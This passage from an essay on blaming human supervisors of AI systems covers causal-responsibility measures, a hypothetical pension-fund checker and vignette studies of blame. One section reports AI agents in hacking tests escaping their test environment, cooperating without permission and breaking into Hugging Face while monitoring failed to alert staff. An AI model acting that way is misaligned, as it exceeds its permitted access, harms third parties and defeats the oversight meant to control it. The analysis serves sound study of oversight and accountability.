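| The interface | Incomplete outputs, poor training | An alert leaves out the old pension figure | The maker and the manager |
| The human | Fatigue, bias, lack of courage | Ruth passes a bad record after six hours of checking | Ruth, and whoever sets her hours |
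| Outside pressures | Unreasonable laws or workplace demands | The directors insist on a date that leaves no time for checks | The directors |

Only the fourth row concerns the supervisor's own failings, and even those may result from how someone else arranged her work. Chiodo and colleagues think trivial monitoring is especially likely to cause fatigue and misplaced trust, because the person has so little to do.

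The table does not show how often each kind of failure happens. Chiodo and colleagues developed their categories from ethics consultations with start-ups and then compared them with the research literature. When another part of the system fails, the supervisor may still be able to prevent the harm. In the Tempe crash, for example, an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision.

More real queries would give a supervisor more influence. But Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person and a machine exchange many questions and answers, it becomes harder to say whose contribution made the difference, even though the record explains more about how they reached the result. In trivial monitoring, the person's contribution is clear because she only let the machine continue. This may make her an easy target for blame even when most of the failure had other causes.

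Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the human fully liable in any of the three arrangements, except perhaps where she was malicious or seriously negligent. For harms that nobody can trace to one contributor, they suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had been exposed to asbestos by several employers, and nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the law so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of these employers.

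### Measuring the human share

Dividing liability by contribution requires a way to measure it. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose measures of causal responsibility. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that proves correct. Anti-fraud systems raise many false alarms, so ignoring the warning at UBS may have been reasonable.

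When a person works with a system repeatedly, Douer and Meyer measure her average share in what happens. They start with how uncertain we would be about the final action if we knew nothing about the system's part in it. Then they ask how much uncertainty would remain if we knew everything that the system had observed, concluded and recommended. The human share is the fraction that remains:

Human share = H(Z | system) / H(Z)

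Here Z is the action taken, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A share of 0 means that the system's part fully determines the action, so the result would have been the same without the person. A share of 1 means that knowing the system's part doesn't help predict the action.

Suppose a program recommends holding half of a bank's payments and releasing the other half, and a clerk makes the final decisions. Before we know the recommendation, the decision on each payment is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit of entropy. If the clerk always follows the program, knowing the recommendation removes all the uncertainty, and her share is 0%. If she reverses one in ten recommendations of each kind, about 0.47 bits remain, so her share is 47% even though she changes only 10% of the decisions. The share doesn't measure how well she decides, since a clerk who ignored the program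 and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%.

An average can't settle a dispute about one event. Douer and Meyer set the human contribution at zero if the system chose and carried out the action alone, as when a car brakes in an emergency without the driver. If the person chose the action, they ask how much of the information behind it came from her and how reasonable her choice was.

Their worked example is abstract, but we can apply its numbers to a clerk who checks payments for fraud.

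1. One in five of the payments she sees is fraudulent.
2. The program flags a payment. Given its known error rates, the flag alone would make the probability of fraud 72%.
3. The clerk's own examination points strongly the other way. Without the flag, it would make the probability 1%.
4. Combining the two sources gives a probability of 8%.
5. Douer and Meyer measure how far this combined estimate is from each separate one, using a scale from 0 to 1 called the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0.58 from the program's estimate and 0.16 from the clerk's. Her share of the information is 0.58 divided by the sum of both distances, or 79% before rounding.
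6. A correct decision is worth 10 points, stopping a good payment costs 10, and releasing a fraudulent one costs 20. Releasing this payment is worth 7.6 points on average, and stopping it is worth −8.4.

The clerk releases the payment, and it turns out to be fraudulent. She supplied most of the information behind the decision, but her choice scores 1 for reasonableness, the highest possible score. Someone who always makes the most reasonable choice on such evidence will still be wrong 8% of the time. A person can therefore have a large causal share in a bad outcome without having done anything blameworthy.

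Ruth's causal share can also be the same in two cases where her blame differs. In variant A, the agent wrote the twelve records without consulting her, so her share is zero. In variant B, she ignored the alert and contributed no information of her own, so her share of the information is also zero. But she is to blame in B, because she had a warning and a duty to respond. Causal share doesn't measure this difference because it compares what the person and the system contributed, while blame also depends on what the person should have done.

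The reasonableness score is closer to a judgment about blame, but it uses the value the person herself places on each outcome. A clerk who didn't care about fraud could score 1 for releasing almost anything. An investigator would have to ask what she ought to have cared about, which cannot be calculated. Douer and Meyer also warn that their average share may be unreliable if the person's behaviour changes over time, for example through the fatigue common in long periods of monitoring.

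Still, the measures could protect supervisors from becoming moral crumple zones. If an employer claims that an operator was in charge, a share close to zero is good evidence that the system made nearly all the decisions.

### What OpenAI's staff could have known

Supervision becomes even harder when many agents work for days at a time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. OpenAI's staff were on the loop, because the tests ran by themselves but staff could stop them.

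In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI describes what its staff saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Signs that an agent was getting around its restrictions | The tests' wider risks did not become clear to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A security alert that they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
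| July 5 | A serious compromise of an internal service, found after an outage | They shut the service down, rebuilt it and blocked known weaknesses, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests and found the connection with Hugging Face on July 20 |

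The worst of the break-in happened between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI discovered its role about a week late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the tests. Those researchers are more like Ruth in variant A than in variant B.

They could not have followed everything the agents did. The research organisation METR examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents over roughly five days, or about nine a minute, day and night. Even afterwards, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

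But OpenAI could have known that its tests were risky without reading every message, because by July 5 staff had seen more than one sign that the agents could get around their restrictions. The company also had automated systems for monitoring the reasoning that its models write as they work, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring the company had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, and by August it had learned from the incident, so we cannot conclude that the system available in early July would have worked as well. Still, the estimate suggests that staff were ignorant partly because of what the company had decided to monitor.

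The responders on June 27 had discovered how the agents were communicating, but OpenAI says that neither the method nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of the response on July 5. A company can have enough information to foresee a danger without any one person having enough. Each person may then have an excuse for failing to foresee it, but whoever was supposed to pass on warnings bears some responsibility for the failure.

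The on-call staff who let the test continue on June 27 are harder to judge. Unlike Ruth in variant B, they investigated the alert, and suspicious activity was less surprising in a test designed to measure hacking ability. Before blaming them, we would need to know what they had been told about when to stop a test and whether they had reason to expect harm outside the company. The decision to resume on July 7 needs a stronger defence, because staff had just found a serious compromise. They had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but they had evidence that the agents could find new ones.

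### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI said publicly on July 21 that its models had been involved. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Confirms 'Significant Security Incident' as Model Hacked Hugging Face*, its chief executive wrote that "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" and thanked Hugging Face for its partnership. OpenAI thus acknowledged causal responsibility but did not say whether anyone was at fault.

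In August the company went further, saying that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed to it. It published two accounts of those warnings on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter statement says "should have". The shorter statement comes closer to accepting blame, because "should" means that the company ought to have responded earlier, not just that it could have, though neither wording settles who is legally liable.

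OpenAI also offered excuses. The agents had used previously unknown software weaknesses, and the technical report attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events. These excuses are more convincing for the route the agents took than for the failure to respond to earlier signs. Anyone who tests hacking agents should expect them to look for unknown weaknesses.

OpenAI did much of what answerability requires by publishing its findings and giving METR access to records. But METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour much better than the staff's. OpenAI set the dates METR would cover, beginning on June 26, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of what staff knew in late May, for example, rests largely on the company's word.

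### Who should answer for weak supervision?

A supervisor has a good excuse for missing something that a careful person in her position would probably have missed too. Given the research on monitoring, this excuse applies more often than people might expect. But Ruth can't use it in variant B, because the alert showed her where to look. She might have a different excuse if hundreds of earlier alerts had been false, but then we would want to know why the fund kept using such a poor alarm.

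Ruth knew that people are bad at watching reliable machines, but that doesn't mean she should have refused the job, as she should have in variant D. Knowing that people sometimes lose concentration is different from knowing that you can't do a particular job. Almost everyone knows the first, and if that were enough to make a person blameworthy, no one could accept such a job without being to blame for what they later missed. Ruth should report signs that the arrangement isn't working, but she does not have to redesign it.

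The manager is in a different position because it was her job to design the plan. If she defends it by saying that Ruth was watching, the evidence that excuses Ruth weakens that defence. The manager should have asked how much a person could notice under those conditions and what would happen to the errors they missed. Relying on Ruth may still have been reasonable, but it is much harder to justify if the fund could easily have added the comparison program or, as Baum and colleagues recommend, set limits for the agent in advance.

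Under the plan, the agent goes ahead if Ruth doesn't answer an alert within ten minutes. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted nearly the opposite rule for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. The same rule at the pension fund would not have helped in variant A, where there was no alert for the twelve records. In variant B, the agent would have waited for Ruth's answer, though she would still have been wrong to ignore the alert.

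## How people assign blame to supervisors of AI systems

Whether people would blame Ruth is a separate question from whether she deserves blame. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people assign blame mainly by giving them a short story, or vignette, in which an AI system causes harm and asking how responsible each party is.

### The nurse and the triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference abstract from 2026, describes two experiments about a hospital that uses an AI system to decide how urgently patients need care. The system misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Four parties might bear some responsibility: the system, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

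In the first experiment, 260 people read about a nurse who was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. They assigned her about the same moral responsibility in the first two cases, but a very different amount when she was out of the loop, with an effect size above 1.39. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect that large puts about 92% of one group beyond the other group's average. The text does not include the direction of the difference, but people presumably held her far less responsible when she could not intervene. Their ratings of the system itself hardly changed.

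In Baum and Laux's terms, the nurse in the loop helps produce the wrong classification, while the nurse on the loop only fails to correct it. The participants apparently gave this difference little weight, perhaps because she could have prevented the death in either case. They blamed her much less when she could not intervene, so they were not simply blaming her for holding the post. But a nurse who is out of the loop may also have no duty to check the system, so we can't tell whether control or duty made the difference.

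The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had designed the system. A well-designed system responded to the reasons that the people concerned would think decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. Poor design slightly raised the ratings of the IT staff and the board (explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation) but made no significant difference to the nurse's ratings.

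Supervisors may therefore struggle to escape blame by pointing to the designers. Blaming the supervisor is not necessarily irrational, since a nurse who ignores a clear warning is at fault however bad the system is. But if poor design hid the error from her, she should be blamed less. The abstract does not specify whether the nurse had any sign of the error or had done everything the hospital expected. It also omits the wording of the question and uses "blame" and "responsibility" interchangeably. It mentions further scenarios, with 3,700 participants in total, so a full paper may answer some of these questions.

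### Having the option to step in

Other experiments suggest that people put a lot of weight on whether someone could have intervened. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if that person could in theory have taken control. *The Illusion of Control*, a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, reports the same pattern for robotic surgery, X-rays and financial decisions. Participants still blamed the manufacturer or hospital more than the operator, although less so when there was a manual override.

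People mainly blame the driver when a partly automated car crashes. According to TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics*, participants did so even though they recognised that the automation had made drivers less able to avoid the crash. The researchers call this mismatch a "culpability gap".

Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports a contrary result. In that study, 164 people read about accidents at work and divided the blame among the worker, the robot and the surroundings. They typically blamed the worker if she was operating the robot, but the robot if she was only monitoring it. The available answers may have affected this result, since participants who thought the manufacturer was at fault could not say so, and blaming the robot was perhaps the closest alternative. Dividing the blame also meant that giving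 more to one party left less for the others, whereas separate rating scales would let participants give every party the top score.

How responsible supervisors feel also depends on whether they have a choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, each participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system could grey some out, leaving six, four, two or one available. On the last flight, every action led to a crash.

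Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. No action could have saved the drone on that flight, so having more options gave participants no more control over the outcome. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on whether they appeared to have a choice. This is understandable, because someone who has picked one of several options will wonder whether another would have prevented the crash.

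Douer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a similar mismatch in a real dairy factory. The automation handled a common fault so much better than the worker that his best option was to follow its indications every time. His causal responsibility, measured by his unique contribution, was zero, but outside observers, such as managers, tended to assign him much more responsibility.

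### The general who sent the aircraft

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a version of Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, not counting those excluded for failing attention checks or answering too quickly. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. About half the participants read about an experienced human pilot, and the others about an AI pilot "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how causally responsible the general and the pilot were for the deaths, and then how morally responsible each was.

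In all three countries, people held the general more morally responsible when he had sent the AI pilot than when he had sent the human pilot. In the United States and Germany, his average rating was clearly above the middle of the scale only with the AI pilot, while in Japan it was above the middle with either pilot. People still held him less responsible for sending the AI pilot than they held the human pilot for dropping the bomb.

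Kneer and Christen point out that this supports Nyholm's view to some extent. But the general also sends the aircraft, and participants may have thought that was reckless. If so, that would be a reason to blame whoever chose the pension fund's agent, rather than to blame Ruth.

Participants also held the AI pilot morally responsible, rating it above the midpoint of the scale on average. The combined rating for the general and the pilot was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI. Kneer and Christen connect this with Danaher's "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. If people want to assign a certain amount of blame, they may assign a supervisor whatever part of it they can't sensibly assign to a machine.

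### When duty and blame are separate questions

In most of these experiments, participants rated how "responsible" someone was, and they might have meant that the task was her job, that she caused the harm or that she deserved blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) avoided some of this confusion by asking about eight kinds of responsibility separately. It reports two studies of about 200 people each. Each participant read eight cases based on real defendants in Florida, half involving a human judge and half an AI program. The judge or program advised on whether to grant bail in one study and made the decision in the other.

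People who agreed that something was the judge's task also tended to agree that she had the authority, skills and obligation to do it. Their answers about causation, praise, blame and compensation formed a second group that correlated with one another. Answerability belonged to neither group and received the highest ratings, while blame and compensation received the lowest.

Ordinary people can apparently think that someone has a duty and owes an explanation without blaming her much. The result fits Kiener's view but does not confirm it, because judges ought to justify their decisions whether or not anyone is harmed. Another limitation is that the participants rated advisers and decision-makers, not people who watched an AI system decide. They also assigned the AI program less duty than the human judge but about the same blame, which is hard to reconcile with Duff's principle that responsibility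 afterwards depends on responsibility beforehand.

The split was even sharper in the small workshop on the sensor for packaged meat. Robaey and colleagues asked the eleven participants, from government, industry and research, to discuss what might go wrong and vote on who should deal with each of eleven problems. The participants assigned the most responsibilities to the developers. They then read about a party where children fell ill after eating hamburgers from a snack bar, which had found some of the sensor pockets torn open. Nine of the eleven thought the developers should have foreseen this, but most blamed the snack bar.

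Some participants explained that the snack bar was to blame until somebody proved the mistake lay elsewhere. Others said the snack bar came first in the chain from the customer's point of view. Robaey and colleagues suggest that people think about root causes when they want to prevent harm, but about the nearest cause once harm has happened. In the pension fund case, people would then assign the duties to the agent's maker but blame Ruth. However, the workshop was too small to generalise from, and the first vote covered many possible risks while the second covered a single event.

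Unlike Lima and colleagues, Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, combined several kinds of responsibility in one score. Three hundred people read about a legal decision that went wrong. The human reviewer's responsibility score fell from 5.56 out of 7 when the AI program only organised documents, to 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation she could revise, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis and she mainly checked for procedural errors. Her power to intervene shrank as the program's role grew, so the study can't separate their effects. The evidence is also weak because Liu and Li cannot establish why 18 of the 318 people they recruited are missing from the results.

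The wording of the questions limits what each study can show:

| Study | What participants rated | What a high rating might mean |
|---|---|---|
| *In the loop, out of sync* | The nurse's moral responsibility (exact wording not given) | Unclear |
| Kneer and Christen | How far the general was "morally responsible" for the deaths | Blame or answerability |
| Faas and colleagues | "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" | Duty, causation or blame |
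| Lima and colleagues | Separate statements, such as that the judge "should be blamed" | Depends on the statement |
| Robaey and colleagues | Who was to blame for the children's illness | Blame, or suspicion until the facts are known |
| Liu and Li | An average of legal responsibility, accountability, blame, duty and responsibility for confirming | A mixture |

People sometimes give similar answers to separate questions about responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had people rate causation, blame and foreseeability for two parties in a story where one asks the other to make money and the other decides by itself to hack banks. Participants gave higher ratings on all three to whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* found that people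 also judged the same harmful medical advice differently depending on whether the sentences presented the AI system as an agent or as an instrument.

### Did the supervisor follow her instructions?

The most useful experiment for Ruth would compare a supervisor who did everything expected of her with one who did not, but none of these studies does this. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) comes closest. It reports three studies of people and autonomous machines, though the people were not supervising the machines. Participants blamed those who broke a norm more than those who kept to it, and it made no difference whether the one who broke it was human or machine. The more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. In the triage experiment, by contrast, poor design increased the blame on others without reducing the blame on the nurse.

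*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that observers saw people who acted selfishly on an AI system's advice as more responsible than people who did so on human advice. This suggests that "the AI told me to" is a poor excuse. But Ruth's excuse in variant A is that she followed her employer's instructions for checking the AI agent, which people may find much more convincing.

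Two theories suggest that people already distinguish between overseeing a project and being to blame for its failures. Lima and colleagues describe the Path Model of Blame, a theory by Bertram Malle and others. It holds that people judge someone who causes harm unintentionally by asking whether she ought to have prevented it and whether she could have. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises an older theory by Kelly Shaver, in which a good excuse reduces blame even if the person remains responsible. If these theories are right, people understand the distinction but are likely to get the facts about Ruth wrong, such as what she could have noticed.

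### What do these judgments prove?

The experiments can be read as evidence against the distinction between prospective and retrospective responsibility. Blame is a human practice, and if most people blame supervisors for being in charge, philosophers who say blame requires a breach of duty may be describing a practice that hardly anyone follows. This reading fits the view, associated with Strawson, that our practice of holding people responsible is more basic than facts about who is responsible.

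But the experiments do not show that people blame supervisors just for being in charge. Ratings of the nurse changed greatly when she was out of the loop, and Lima and colleagues found that people rate duty and blame quite differently. The participants who held General Smith responsible also held his AI pilot responsible, which almost no philosopher would accept. Anyone who relies on the participants' judgment of the general has to explain why they were wrong about the pilot.

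A defender of this reading could reply that people misunderstand machines but have a lifetime's experience of judging other people. This reply is fair when the supervisor's job is familiar, but weaker when she has to watch a reliable machine for weeks, because few people know how hard that is. Ignorance of this difficulty can't be the whole explanation, however, because participants in the Delft study blamed the drivers even though they knew the drivers were less able to avoid the crashes.

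On the other reading, the experiments show that people assign blame unfairly, and the distinction should correct this. The best evidence is the Delft study and the dairy, where people held someone responsible for an outcome he had little or no power to change. Elish's moral crumple zone would then result partly from how people judge, even when no company is trying to shift the blame.

This reading also has difficulties. The managers who called the dairy worker responsible may only have meant, correctly, that watching the machines was his job. A manual mode can also be a good reason to blame a supervisor, because she can fail to take control only if she has a way to take it. Blaming her is unfair only if she had no reason to use it. An experiment can't show by itself that a judgment is unfair. That requires an argument about what blame requires, such as the argument from breach, and someone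 who rejects that argument will see no error in the judgment.

The second reading is still more plausible, at least as a warning. People can tell duty from blame when asked about each separately, but they may not when asked only who was "responsible". If an inquiry at the pension fund asked staff to name the person responsible for the transfer, they would probably name Ruth, and it would be a mistake to treat their answer as a finding that she was at fault.

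A better test would have each participant read either variant A or variant B, including whether the checks were adequate and what a careful person could have noticed. Participants would then judge separately whether protecting the pensions was her job, whether she contributed to the loss, whether she should explain herself and whether she deserves blame. If people distinguish duty from blame, they should assign her the same duty in both variants but far more blame in B. If they still blamed her heavily in A, after agreeing that nobody could reasonably have asked more of her, the first reading would have much better support.
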